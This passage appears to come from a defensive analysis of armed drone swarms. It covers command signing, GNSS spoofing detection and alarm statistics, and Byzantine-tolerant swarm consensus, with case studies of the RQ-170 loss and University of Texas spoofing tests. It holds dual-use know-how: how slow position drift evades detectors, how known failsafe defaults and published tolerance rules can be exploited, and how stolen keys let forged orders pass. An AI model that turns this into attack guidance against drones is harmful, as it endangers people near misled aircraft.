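PX4 and ArduPilot both exchange messages with the ground in a format called MAVLink, which has optional authentication. According to MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, the sender computes a signature from the whole message, the time and a secret key, and the drone repeats the calculation and compares the results. The signature has 48 bits, so a forger without the key has about one chance in 281 trillion of guessing it. The time must increase with every message on a link, which stops an enemy from recording a genuine order and sending it again later.

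A failed signature can also help a drone tell an attack from a fault. Radio messages normally carry a checksum, a short number used to detect whether noise has damaged the contents. If a message passes its checksum but fails its signature check, it probably arrived intact from somebody without the right key. The sender could be an enemy or a friendly crew that loaded the wrong key.

According to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, message signing is off by default, and a drone with no stored key accepts every message even when signing is on. Delay is a poor reason to leave it off. In *Multi-Layer AI Sensor System for Real-Time GPS Spoofing Detection*, Alsarhan, Khassawneh and colleagues (2026) found that a lightweight layer that both encrypts and authenticates commands added 1.79 milliseconds.

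Key handling is the weaker part. PX4 stores the key on the drone's memory card, where anyone with the card can read it. The same key both creates and checks signatures, so an enemy who recovers a crashed drone could sign orders that other drones with that key would accept. Signing orders with a private key that stays on the ground avoids this. Loading new keys before each mission limits the damage, but does not protect drones still in the air when the enemy reads the card.

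### Where the drone is

A drone with authenticated orders can still fly to the wrong place, because its satellite position arrives by a separate signal. The usual check compares that position with readings from the drone's own motion sensors. If the satellite position jumps 300 metres sideways and the sensors register no turn, something is wrong.

This check should catch much of the spoofing that drones meet today. Romano, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the Effects of Detected GNSS Spoofing Patterns on an Aircraft*, found that the most common false tracks worldwide are circles of various sizes and speeds. If a drone is flying straight while its satellite position moves in circles, the contradiction is obvious. In their simulations, some patterns still crashed the drone, and a heading source that did not depend on satellites helped prevent this.

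Motion sensors help much less against a gradual change, because their own error also grows gradually. Adding cameras gives a better reference, since software can measure how far the ground has shifted between pictures. But Mouzai, Riahla and colleagues note in *Exploring Multi-Channel GPS Receivers for Detecting Spoofing Attacks on UAVs* (2025) that this works poorly at night and over water or snow. Blurred pictures can also produce a disagreement that the software wrongly flags as spoofing.

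Drones in a swarm can also compare their raw satellite readings for signs that the signals come from a single transmitter, as *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) proposes.

### What the satellite signal itself gives away

A receiver can also examine the signal before using it. False signals often differ from genuine ones in strength, and *GNSS Spoofing Detection Method Based on the Pseudorange Difference Between Epochs* describes checks on strength and distortion as the most widely deployed kind and as effective against unsophisticated attacks. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025) reports one of the fairer trials. The researchers set their alarm thresholds with data from Stanford University, then tested them on live jamming and spoofing at Jammertest, an annual outdoor trial in Norway. The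 results show that cheap receivers can detect real attacks, although these receivers were not on a drone in flight.

A signal's direction is harder to fake than its strength. Genuine signals come from satellites spread across the sky, while one transmitter sends all its false signals from the same place. Mouzai and colleagues rate direction as the best check against a single transmitter, but several transmitters in different places can defeat it, and signals that bounce off buildings can cause false alarms. Even purpose-built ground equipment makes mistakes. ESA's *Final Presentation Project STAGER by GMV & ENAIRE* summarises a project in which the monitor correctly flagged the signals of three satellites as false but wrongly flagged those of two others. Carrying several antennas may also make a small drone too heavy or expensive.

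The more thorough solution is for satellites to send signals that receivers can authenticate. The American military has a more jam-resistant signal, M-code, that only its own receivers can use. The first satellite able to broadcast it was launched in 2005. *GPS Modernization* (September 2024), by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, reported that delays to ground equipment and receivers still prevented widespread use.

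ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026) describes a free, open alternative from Europe's Galileo satellites. Since July 2025, the service has added a digital signature to the navigation data. Many existing receivers need only new software to use it. In live tests at Jammertest, receivers using the service distinguished genuine navigation messages from altered ones.

Galileo's signal authentication service has limits that matter to a weapon. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) restricts it to purposes that do not affect human life, unless an approved system complements it. EUSPA, the EU's space agency, lists slower first positions and energy use among the barriers to adoption, and the service covers only Galileo for now. It authenticates the data in each signal but not the signal's travel time, which a receiver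 uses to calculate its position. ESA plans to protect that measurement too with a later generation of satellites. Until then, a valid signature is good evidence that the data are genuine but does not prove the position. A missing signature may mean only that reception is poor.

### Whether the order makes sense

If an enemy has the right signing key, a drone can only judge an order by its content, which it can compare with its contingency plan. An order to attack something across the neutral border fails this check even if the signature is valid, as does an order that needs more battery than the drone has left.

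Checking whether orders fit the plan mostly catches careless enemies, because an enemy who understands the plan will send orders that fit it. The check can also reject the operator's genuine orders in an emergency, when they look most unusual. Software should therefore apply it only to orders that would widen what the drone may do, and accept any authenticated cancellation.

### How well detectors do in tests

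Published detection rates for drones range from poor to nearly perfect, largely because researchers test in different ways. The most informative recent test is Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Detection-Aware Delayed Multi-Sensor Fusion for UAV GNSS Spoofing Mitigation*. They compared the satellite position with an estimate from cameras and motion sensors. For each reading they calculated d, the squared gap between the two positions divided by the uncertainty they expected in it. The detector then kept a running total s:

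s = max(0, previous s + d − κ)

Here κ is the amount of disagreement the detector ignores, and the alarm sounds when s reaches a threshold γ. In one setting κ was 17 and γ was 15. Five readings in a row with d = 20 would each add 3 to s, which is enough to set off the alarm, while readings with d = 16 would never add anything.

The researchers flew a simulated drone on a security patrol over a campus. Each flight lasted two minutes, and 70 to 80 seconds in, a false satellite position began to drift away from the true one at a constant speed. They ran 100 flights for each setting. Most earlier tests added false positions to recordings, but here the simulated autopilot reacted to them, which changed the later camera images, as it would in a real flight.

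They also held each satellite reading back for some seconds before letting it correct the other sensors. The length of that wait, which they call the time window, made a large difference to the result:

| Time window | Attacks detected at 0.5 m/s | Attacks detected at 1 m/s | Average position error with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0% | 0% | 0.53 m |
| 5 s | 0% | 100% | 1.02 m |
| 10 s | 96% | 100% | 1.40 m |
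| 15 s | 100% | 100% | 1.85 m |
| 20 s | 100% | 100% | 2.19 m |

With the ten-second window, the alarm for the slower drift came about nine seconds after the attack began, when the false position was only about 4.5 metres off. About 3% of safe flights produced a false alarm. Windows of 20 seconds or more raised the false alarm rate to between 10% and 20%, so lengthening the window eventually stops being worthwhile.

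The researchers repeated two of these cases on a real quadrotor that stood still on an indoor bench and received the false signals by cable. With a ten-second window, the method detected the slow drift after about nine seconds, but with a five-second window it missed the drift. The test confirms that the method runs on small hardware, but it did not cover flight.

The 3% false alarm rate is for flights of about two minutes. If the rate stayed the same, a drone on a 24-minute flight would have a 31% chance of at least one false alarm. A group of twenty drones on a two-minute flight would have a 46% chance of at least one.

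Machine learning has done better in one comparison, which used modelled drones and artificial noise. In *Learning-based Detection of GPS Spoofing Attack for Quadrotors*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to spot unusual differences between predicted and measured positions. It detected 93% to 97% of the attacked data, compared with 58% to 77% for older statistical methods, and 89% to 92% of its alarms were correct. The team also set up a real quadrotor and a real attack, but did not report separate results for them or how long the model took to raise an alarm.

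Alsarhan and colleagues reported that their model was 99.99% accurate, but it seems unlikely to do as well in the field. They used recorded flight data and inserted the attacks with software, so the drone never reacted to a false position. One of the main warning signs was a growing gap between the readings of two satellite receivers when an attack altered only one of them. A false signal sent over the air would probably fool both receivers in the same way. The model also took the time of each reading as an input, so it may have learned when the attacks in the recordings occurred.

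None of the three papers gives a detection rate for a drone that met a false radio signal in flight. Such tests require an isolated site and official permission because the signal can leak and mislead other aircraft. The gap matters to an army because vibration, haste and bad weather are likely to make results in the field worse than those reported.

### Why a slow drift is the hardest to notice

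The failures with the short window follow from how the drone corrects its position estimate. The estimate comes from cameras and motion sensors and drifts, so the software keeps pulling it towards the satellite position. If the satellite position is false and moves slowly, the software treats the growing gap between the two as sensor drift and corrects for it. The estimate that should have exposed the attack then follows the false position, so the gap shrinks and does not trigger the alarm.

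Zhang and colleagues saw this happen in simulation. About five seconds into one attack, the running total rose sharply but fell short of the threshold. The software then accepted the false readings, and the total stopped growing. Holding readings back helps because the reference stays tied to positions from before the attack, but the drone then relies for longer on sensors whose readings drift. The researchers acknowledge that no window can guarantee detection of an arbitrarily slow attack.

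Work on satellite-timed clocks for mobile phone networks shows the same pattern. In *GNSS Spoofing Detection in TDD Networks* (2026), a detector caught more than 95% of faster clock drifts within five minutes, with false alarms below 1%, but the slowest drift barely rose above ordinary noise in that time.

More data would help, but collecting it takes time. *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (Panda and Guo, 2025) tries to reduce that delay by monitoring for sudden changes in how favorably a learned flight controller rates its own situation. The paper reports fewer missed attacks and fewer false alarms than conventional detectors.

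A slow drift can still do harm. An unnoticed drift of half a metre per second puts a drone 720 metres off course after a 24-minute flight home. In the three minutes before a strike, it adds up to 90 metres, enough to hit a different building if the drone aims at coordinates without checking what its camera sees.

### What an alarm is worth

If a detector catches 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 2% of safe missions, the chance that an alarm is real depends on how often the enemy attacks.

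Take 10,000 missions, of which the enemy attacks one in ten:

- Of the 1,000 attacked missions, 950 raise an alarm.
- Of the 9,000 safe missions, 180 raise an alarm.
- An alarm therefore means an attack in 950 of 1,130 cases, or 84%.

If the enemy attacks only one mission in a hundred:

- Of the 100 attacked missions, 95 raise an alarm.
- Of the 9,900 safe missions, 198 raise an alarm.
- An alarm now means an attack in 95 of 293 cases, or 32%.

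If p is the share of missions under attack, the probability that an alarm reflects a real attack is 0.95p / (0.95p + 0.02(1 − p)). It reaches one half when the enemy attacks about one mission in 49.

With the same detector, an alarm near the front is probably right, so a drone that locks its weapon and leaves will seldom do so needlessly. On a supply route far behind the front, about two alarms in three are false, so a drone that abandoned its cargo at each one would mostly be reacting to faults. Planners should set the response to an alarm separately for each stretch of the route, as they already do for a lost link.

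The same arithmetic explains why good laboratory results can mislead. In Wang and colleagues' test, about nine in ten alarms were correct, but that share depends on how much of the test data contained attacks. If a unit encounters attacks less often than the test did, a larger share of the same software's alarms will be false.

Commanders rarely know the true rate of attack, which can change overnight when the enemy moves a transmitter. They can estimate it roughly from recent flights in the area and should review the estimate often.

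### Suspicion by degrees

If a drone can only treat its command link as "trusted" or "compromised", its designers must choose a single threshold for switching between the two. A low threshold lets false alarms end many missions, while a high one leaves the drone obeying a hostile signal for longer. With several steps, designers can make the early ones sensitive, because the responses at those steps disrupt the mission very little.

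It makes sense for a drone to take a precaution when the probability of an attack is above C / (C + H), where C is the harm from acting on a false alarm and H is the harm from ignoring a real attack. Suppose that refusing a genuine new strike order does a tenth as much harm as obeying a false one. The drone should then refuse new strike orders at any probability above 9%. If abandoning the task because of a false alarm does as much harm as continuing under attack, the drone should abandon it only above 50%. At 32%, it would therefore refuse new strike orders but continue its task, and at 84% it would also abandon the task. A planner has to guess how much harm each mistake would do, taking into account the people on the ground.

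A second check can move the probability a long way. The table assumes that both checks have the same error rates and that their errors are independent:

| Result of the checks | One mission in 100 attacked | One mission in ten attacked |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 32% | 84% |
| One alarm, second check quiet | 2% | 21% |
| Two alarms | 96% | 99.6% |

Making the checks independent is difficult. Two checks that both use the camera will fail together in fog, and then the second adds little. Checking a signature on the satellite data and comparing that data with the camera images works better, because hardly any single fault disrupts both.

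Researchers and companies have begun to build graded responses. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) recommends flight software that adjusts a drone's autonomy or mission when spoofing is suspected. A Japanese demonstration with a delivery drone did part of this, as Inside Unmanned Systems' *Japanese QZSS Authentication for Spoof-Proof Drone Delivery* reports. The drone used digitally signed satellite signals. It alerted the ground when any of them were false, then continued by itself if only some were false or handed control to a pilot if all were. The organisers used a wired set-up and a simulated environment, and the report gives no error rates. A jammed military drone has no pilot to hand over to, so its last step has to be one it can carry out alone.

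A drone should need more evidence to resume normal operation than to leave it. For example, Zhang and colleagues' detector stays on alert until enough later readings agree. Wang and colleagues' drone stops using satellite data after an alarm, flies on cameras and motion sensors, and resumes using satellite data once it is secure again. An armed drone can restore its navigation this way, but only a person should restore its permission to strike, because otherwise an enemy could wait out the alarm.

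Responding to suspicion in steps has drawbacks too, because each extra step gives engineers more combinations to test and crews more behaviour to remember. A drone may also be too close to its target to work through the steps. At 100 km/h it covers 250 metres in the nine seconds that Zhang and colleagues' detector took to flag a slow drift. Three steps are probably enough. The drone would first refuse new strike orders, then lock its weapon and abandon the task, then go home or land. In the last seconds before impact, it should go straight to the second step if any check on its position fails.

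In the twenty-drone case, the jamming alone moves every drone to the first step, so the order to change targets can only cancel strikes. The two drones whose satellite positions don't match their motion sensors lock their weapons and use their cameras to find out which reading is wrong. If the camera images match the motion sensors, the satellite position is probably false, and the drone flies home without it. If they match the satellite position, a motion sensor has probably failed, and the drone can fly home by satellite and wait for a repair. In fog the camera can't show which reading is wrong, so the drone has to treat the fault as an attack.

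The other eighteen drones have raised no alarm, but a slow drift might not have triggered one yet, so their strike approvals still expire on time.

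## What one compromised drone can do to the rest

A drone in a swarm acts on its neighbours' reports as well as its own sensor data, so a compromised member can harm the others without attacking their command links. It can pass on a false order, send a false position that the others steer by, or raise a false alarm that sends them all home.

A compromised drone can do more harm when the drones decide more among themselves. Most groups still take instructions from one central controller, according to Fraunhofer's *Innovation From Above* (2026), a press release from a German research organisation developing a decentralised alternative. Under central control, a compromised drone can mislead the operator but has little direct influence on the other drones. Armies that want drones to take over each other's targets under jamming have to accept a greater risk that one compromised drone will affect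 the rest.

Two simulations from October 2026 suggest how far false information can spread. In *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces*, drones mapped twelve spaces together. Without a defence, a strong attacker raised the number of false cells in the map of a typical healthy drone (one neither faulty nor under enemy control) from 63 to 16,549. In *Defending Consensus-Based Cooperative Sensing Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks*, a false belief spread from neighbour to neighbour until it had misled about 60% of the healthy members. A standard method of combining reports, which assumes that members err independently, then failed almost completely.

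### Why seven drones can withstand two

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) contains the classic result on this problem. It describes generals around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger, and some of whom may be traitors. The loyal generals must all follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

Three drones cannot be sure of agreeing on an order if one is compromised and the messages carry no signatures. Suppose a lead drone tells drone A to attack, and drone B tells A that the lead said to return. Either B is lying about the order, or the lead gave the two drones different orders. A receives the same messages in both cases, so it has no way to work out which drone is compromised.

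With a fourth drone, the group can tolerate one compromised member. The lead sends its order to the other three, each repeats what it received to the other two, and each follows the majority. If one of the three repeats a false order, each of the other two still has two correct copies out of three. If the lead is compromised and sends three different orders, the three drones end up with the same set of conflicting orders and apply the same rule, such as returning when there is no majority.

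In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to withstand f compromised ones, so seven drones can withstand two and twenty can withstand six. The number of messages rises steeply because the drones must repeat what they heard from each other in f + 1 rounds. Seven drones need three rounds and 156 messages to agree on one order. Twenty drones guarding against six would need more than 250 million messages with the original method, though combining messages would reduce that number.

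Jamming also uses up the group's tolerance for faulty members. With unsigned messages, the drones can't distinguish a broken link between two members from a fault in one of them. A group of seven that already has one compromised member could exceed its limit if an enemy jammed the link within each of two separate pairs of the other drones.

Signatures make the problem much easier. If each drone signs what it passes on, a compromised member cannot forge an order from the lead, and the others can detect a lead that signs two different orders by comparing the orders. Three drones can then withstand one compromised member, and the swarm no longer needs a fixed ratio of healthy to compromised drones. But a compromised relay can still withhold a message, so the healthy drones need a path to each other that runs only through healthy drones.

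Signing messages works only if each drone has its own key. If the drones share one key, a compromised drone can sign as any other drone or as the operator. This is worse than having no signatures, because even the result for unsigned messages assumes that each drone knows who sent a message.

Agreement among the drones also doesn't make an order genuine. If an enemy sends the swarm an order using the operator's stolen key, the drones can follow the agreement procedure correctly and all agree to carry it out.

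### Discarding the extreme values

Drones flying together must constantly agree on numbers such as heading or speed, and exchanging hundreds of messages for each one would be too slow. Instead, each drone usually averages its own value with its neighbours' and repeats this until the values converge. One compromised drone can defeat this method by never changing its own value.

Suppose seven drones can all hear each other. Six healthy ones start with headings of 88°, 89°, 90°, 91°, 92° and 93°, and the seventh always reports 180°. After one round of averaging all seven headings, the six are heading about 103°. After ten rounds they are at about 161°, and they keep turning towards 180°.

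A filter described by LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, prevents this. Its name is W-MSR, short for Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced. Before launch, the planner chooses F, the number of compromised members to guard against. In each round, every drone then does the following:

1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. It discards the F largest of those above its own value, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the smallest values below its own.
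3. It averages what is left with its own value.

With F = 1, the drone at 88° discards only the 180°, because no neighbour has a smaller value than its own, and moves to 90.5°. The other five discard both the 180° and the 88°, and all move to 91°. One round has reduced the spread among the healthy drones from five degrees to half a degree, and the false report has had no effect.

A cleverer attacker would report a believable value, such as 92.5°. The filter may keep it, so the attacker can pull the group towards one end of the group's original range, but never outside it. Over 10 km, a five-degree range spans about 870 metres, which hardly matters for keeping formation but could matter a great deal for a strike.

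If the planner sets F = 1 and two drones report 180°, each healthy drone discards one of these reports and includes the other in its average, so the whole group turns again.

### The links the filter needs

Each drone discards extreme values, so it needs plenty of neighbours. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example of eight drones in two groups of four, in which each drone hears the rest of its own group and two members of the other. If one group is heading 80°, the other is heading 100°, and the planner has set F = 2, every drone discards the two outside values as extremes and averages only with its own group. The two groups therefore never agree, even though no drone is compromised.

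A condition called robustness rules out such cases. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of its drones, at least one group contains a drone with r or more neighbours outside that group. According to *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017), (2F + 1)-robustness is sufficient for W-MSR.

If every drone can hear every other, the robustness is half the number of drones, rounded up. The seven drones in the example are therefore 4-robust, and they need only 3-robustness to withstand one compromised drone. Withstanding two takes 5-robustness, and so at least nine drones. Seven would be enough to withstand two if each compromised drone had to send all its neighbours the same message, as in a broadcast that they all receive. In a mesh where drones message each neighbour separately, planners should assume that a compromised drone can send different messages to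 different neighbours.

In *Resilient Flocking for Mobile Robot Teams*, Saulnier, Saldaña and colleagues (2017) simulated twenty moving robots trying to agree on a direction while their links kept changing and up to two of them sent false values. Checking robustness exactly takes too long in a large network, so the robots used a simpler measure of how well connected they were and moved closer together when it fell too low. With the filter and enough links, the healthy robots agreed on a direction within the range of their original directions. In one run with plain averaging, and in another with the filter but too few links, they all ended up following a single false robot.

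Moving closer together makes a military swarm easier for one jammer to cover and for air defences to hit. The method also assumes that a compromised robot sends false messages but still moves as agreed, and an enemy in control of a drone has no reason to keep to the agreed movements.

### What tests with robots have shown

Researchers at the Université Libre de Bruxelles have tried another approach, in which robots keep a blockchain, a shared record that no single robot can rewrite. *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms* (Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo, 2020) describes an early version. *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023) describes a later one, in which robots had to deposit tokens to submit a measurement. Only robots whose measurement was close to the group's earned tokens, so a robot that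 kept submitting false measurements eventually ran out of tokens and could no longer take part. The researchers' summary on Robohub (2023), published under the same title, reports that the method worked without human intervention on both real and simulated robots.

The group has since found a weakness in it. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) had robots estimate what share of a floor was white. The correct answer was 25%. The older method accepted any estimate within ten percentage points of the group's average, and every robot could read that rule. Compromised robots that reported nine points below the average passed every time and pulled the group's estimate towards zero.

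One new method lets each robot judge the others by criteria it keeps to itself. Robots regularly submit lists of suspects, and the swarm expels any robot that appears on at least half of the lists. Newcomers cannot vote until they have contributed a set number of acceptable measurements. In the hardest simulation, twelve healthy robots faced compromised ones, and two more compromised robots joined for every robot expelled. When newcomers could vote after one measurement, compromised robots took over the swarm completely in the worst period. With a requirement of ten measurements, their share peaked at about 80% but fell below a third once no more arrived. Four runs with eight real robots, one run for each setting, followed the simulations fairly closely.

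A military swarm would not normally let unknown drones join in flight, but the waiting period would make sense for a replacement drone or one that returns after a long silence. Speed is a bigger obstacle, because the simulated robots reviewed each other only about every eight minutes and a drone may be three minutes from its target.

Voting also assumes that most voters are healthy, and an enemy can break that assumption by making one robot pose as several. *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (Kaminsky, Vékássy and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence against this on eight small wheeled robots. Five healthy robots had to agree on a heading while three malicious ones posed as nine. Each healthy robot measured the directions from which radio messages arrived, since several "robots" transmitting from the same direction are probably one. It trusted no other robot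 at first and accepted a neighbour only when enough measurements supported it.

In 35 trials of the new method, the healthy robots never trusted a false neighbour, and they needed about 40 measurements per link to classify every neighbour correctly. An older method, which trusted neighbours until the evidence suggested otherwise, accepted about 70 false messages per trial. Its robots ended on a heading outside the healthy range every time. In simulations with 500 healthy and 500 malicious robots, healthy robots using the new method still never trusted a malicious one.

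This is probably the most useful result for a jammed swarm, because it does not need an uncompromised majority. But it assumes that the set of compromised links never changes, and an enemy may take over a drone halfway through a mission. Checking directions would also probably miss a captured drone that transmits only under its own name. Physical tests have so far used only a few ground robots, with twelve in *Swarm Oracle* (2025) and eight in each of the two 2026 studies.

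### When all the drones hear the same false signal

Every method that compares drones with each other depends on their making different mistakes. If one transmitter sends a false satellite position to the whole swarm, all the drones may report matching errors, and the filter will find no extreme values to discard. Lamport and colleagues recognised that their procedure guarantees only that all members use the same input, not that the input is correct.

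A single cause can disable many drones at once. In October 2018, 46 of the 100 drones in a light show over Hong Kong's Victoria Harbour fell. The organisers blamed interference with GPS. South China Morning Post's *HK$1 million in damage caused by GPS jamming* quotes the tourism board's executive director as saying that the drones had technology to send them back to their take-off point, but that the signals were so strong that many dropped. An initial police investigation ruled out hacking, according to South China Morning Post's *Drone display at Hong Kong Wine & Dine Festival cancelled*. Neither report explains why the other 54 drones stayed up.

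The show drones flew a fixed choreography, so we can learn little from the case about how a swarm makes decisions. But it does suggest that 46 drones with the same receiver and the same return function offer much less protection than 46 independent safeguards would. If the jammer had sent a believable false position instead, the drones could have compared readings and found nothing wrong.

Adding a different kind of sensor helps protect a swarm against false position signals, while adding more drones with the same sensor does not. Some drones could carry cameras that match the ground to stored images, and others could carry receivers that check signed satellite data. The swarm should count how many kinds of sensor agree on a position, not how many drones. If thirty drones report a position based on unsigned satellite signals and two report a different one from their cameras, the swarm should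 give the two at least as much weight as the thirty.

### How many alarms should count

A large swarm will often have a false alarm somewhere. If each of fifty drones has a 2% chance of raising one during a mission, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. A swarm of this size that returned to base at the first alarm would abandon most of its missions because of false alarms.

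The usual answer is a quorum, a minimum number of alarms before the whole group reacts. Compromised members can add alarms of their own, so the quorum has to allow for them:

| Alarms needed | Chance of a false group alarm, all drones healthy | Same, with two compromised drones that always raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 100% |
| 2 | 26% | 100% |
| 3 | 8% | 62% |
| 4 | 2% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 7% |

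A quorum of three seems adequate until two members are compromised, because a single mistake by any of the other 48 is then enough to send the whole swarm home. Raising the quorum by the number of compromised members the planner expects, in this case from three to five, brings the rate of mistaken returns back to about what it was.

A higher quorum can miss a real attack that affects only a few drones. Suppose an enemy spoofs three of the fifty, and each drone detects an attack 95% of the time. Counting false alarms from the other 47, the swarm will react 94% of the time with a quorum of three, but only 22% of the time with a quorum of five, which requires at least two false alarms. The table's figures hold only if the drones' errors are independent. If fog sets off every drone's alarm on 2% of missions, the swarm will raise a false alarm on those missions whatever the quorum.

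Each drone should probably be able to take its own precautions, such as locking its weapon, without a vote, but anything that binds the others should require a quorum. Sending the entire swarm home should take several alarms, preferably from different kinds of sensor. The swarm should never be able to vote to restore permission to strike or to add a target, because an enemy who had compromised enough drones could win the vote.

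### Expelling a suspect

When a swarm expels a drone, the other drones stop using its reports and replace any key they share with it. The expelled drone may still carry a live warhead and a copy of the plan.

Expelling the wrong drone also weakens the group. Suppose two drones in a group of seven are compromised, which is the most a group that size can withstand. If the group wrongly expels two healthy drones, five remain, and a group of five can withstand only one compromised member. In Zakir and colleagues' simulations, healthy robots were expelled fairly often, especially when the compromised ones reported believable values. In some runs, so many robots were expelled that the shared record stopped updating and the swarm could not expel any more.

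Suspending a suspect drone therefore seems better than expelling it. The others can ignore its reports when making group decisions but still listen for its position to avoid collisions, and the operator can decide its status once the link is back. If the drone is healthy, suspending it does little harm, provided it can fly home on its own plan.

### Scatter, split or act as one

A swarm that suspects one of its members can stay together, break into smaller groups, or let each drone continue alone.

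A swarm can outvote more compromised drones if it stays together. Twenty drones with unsigned messages can withstand any six compromised members, but with seven, the guarantee fails for the whole swarm. Splitting into smaller groups limits the damage. In five groups of four, each group can withstand one compromised member. If two of the twenty are compromised at random, there is a 16% chance that they land in the same group, and they could then mislead only the two healthy drones in it.

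A drone that continues alone no longer receives reports from its neighbours, so a compromised member cannot mislead it with false ones. But it loses any warning from the others that its position is wrong, and no other drone takes over its target if it is shot down. The contingency plan also needs to give drones that scatter separate heights or routes, or they may collide.

A drone need not trust its neighbours equally for every decision. Drones can keep sharing positions to stay apart, since a false position report usually does little harm and a drone's own sensors can often detect it. For strikes, each drone should rely on the target, area and time limit it received before launch, and use its neighbours' reports only as reasons not to strike.

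In the twenty-drone case, two drones report satellite positions that don't match their motion sensors. At a 2% false alarm rate per drone, two or more of the twenty would raise false alarms on about 6% of missions. That is rare enough that, with jamming under way, the other drones should take the alarms seriously. The eighteen should not simply outvote the two, because they may all be following the same false signal and only the two may have detected it.

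The two drones lock their weapons and leave the group. The five drones attacking the field guns don't turn back, because two compromised drones could have invented the two alarms. Before striking, though, each of the five must use its own cameras to check that the gun matches its stored description. A drone that can't confirm the match locks its weapon and goes home.

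## Can an enemy exploit a known default?

An enemy who knows how a swarm reacts to trouble can cause that trouble to get the reaction. If the drones land when their link fails, a jammer can bring them down where enemy troops will collect them. If they carry on, false navigation signals may lead them off course. An enemy can also exploit a quorum rule, because if three alarms send fifty drones home, the enemy needs to set off only three.

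Armies cannot keep a fixed default secret for long. Makers of open-source autopilots publish their defaults in manuals, an army that repeatedly jams the same type of drone can see how it responds, and crashed drones still contain their software. Planners should therefore assume the enemy knows any default that never changes. It is harder to establish how much an enemy can do with that knowledge.

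### The American drone that landed in Iran

In December 2011 Iranian television showed a nearly undamaged American RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth reconnaissance drone that had been on a mission for the CIA. American officials said the drone was programmed to fly back to base if it lost its data link, Dawn (2011) reported. This was one of their main reasons for suspecting a malfunction, because a drone that had only been jammed should have returned.

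In the Iranian account, that default was the weakness. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer* quotes an unnamed engineer as saying that Iranian specialists cut the drone's links, which left it flying on autopilot, and then gave it a false position so that it landed in Iran at what its software took for its base in Afghanistan. The engineer said the two places differed in altitude by a few metres, which explained the damage to the drone's underside.

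Western specialists told the newspaper that this was plausible, but others doubt it. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) called the Iranian claims "highly questionable" because the drone should have been using encrypted military GPS signals, which are very hard to imitate. The paper mentions a conjecture that the drone might have fallen back on civil signals after losing the military ones, but nobody has shown publicly that it did. American engineers also objected that the RQ-170 navigates mainly by motion sensors.

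The American account has gaps too. A Pentagon spokesman denied that hostile activity had brought the drone down (Martinez, 2011, *U.S. Drone on CIA Mission Before Crashing Into Iran*). Government Executive's *Officials* (2011) reported that officials suspected a navigation failure and had no evidence of hacking, but added that it was unclear how they would know. After a ten-week review, CIA investigators blamed one of the drone's three main data streams, according to Fox News. Bad data may have led the operator to land the drone by mistake. A congressional official ruled out Iranian jamming, but the investigators could not reproduce the fault. The head of the Air Force said the service understood the cause but would not name it (Iran Times, *US Air Force says it knows what brought drone down*).

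Neither government has published flight data that would settle whether Iran jammed the link, whether it supplied a false position, or whether the drone ever tried to return home. In 2013 Iran broadcast video that it said came from the drone's memory. If the video is genuine, Iranian engineers read some of the drone's stored data, but the video does not show that they steered the aircraft.

The case is therefore weak evidence that an enemy can exploit a return default, but better evidence that such a default needs a backup, since the drone did not get home on either account. American officials had hoped it would destroy itself, but it did not. Some of its software was meant to corrupt itself after losing contact, and Government Executive reported that officials did not know which parts had done so.

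### Two experiments on civilian drones

The Iranian claim was one reason a University of Texas team decided to test publicly whether false GPS signals could take over a drone, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012). The US Department of Homeland Security invited the team to White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, where the test took place on 19 June 2012. The target was the university's own Hornet Mini, an uncrewed helicopter about five feet long. Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace* puts its price at $80,000.

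In this test and others at the university, Shepard and colleagues briefly controlled the drone in all three dimensions and forced it downward in the last three demonstrations. The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* describes this as the first unequivocal proof that such a takeover is feasible.

The conditions favoured the attackers, because the drone had no protection against spoofing and was hovering with a safety pilot ready to step in. The team found that making a drone crash was easy but steering it precisely was hard. *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) extended the work by simulating an attack on a moving drone. Later researchers judged that the simulated attack could push the drone roughly the intended way, with frequent changes of direction.

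Shepard and colleagues recommended that regulators require spoof-resistant navigation on non-recreational civil drones above 18 pounds. A system would pass if it withstood or detected each of four standard attacks in a laboratory. Detection would be most useful if the drone also had a suitable way of flying without GPS. They also wanted civil GPS signals to carry digital signatures, as those from Europe's Galileo satellites now do. The 18-pound threshold would have exempted the Hornet Mini, which weighs about ten pounds, and would exempt many small drones that armies now use.

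In Texas the drone's failsafe played no part, because the drone detected nothing wrong. *Tractor Beam* (Noh, Kwon and colleagues, 2019), a study from the South Korean university KAIST, examined failsafes directly. Its aim was to protect places such as airports from drones carrying explosives. Jamming makes many consumer drones hover or land, which leaves the explosives at the site, so the researchers wanted to lead the drone away instead.

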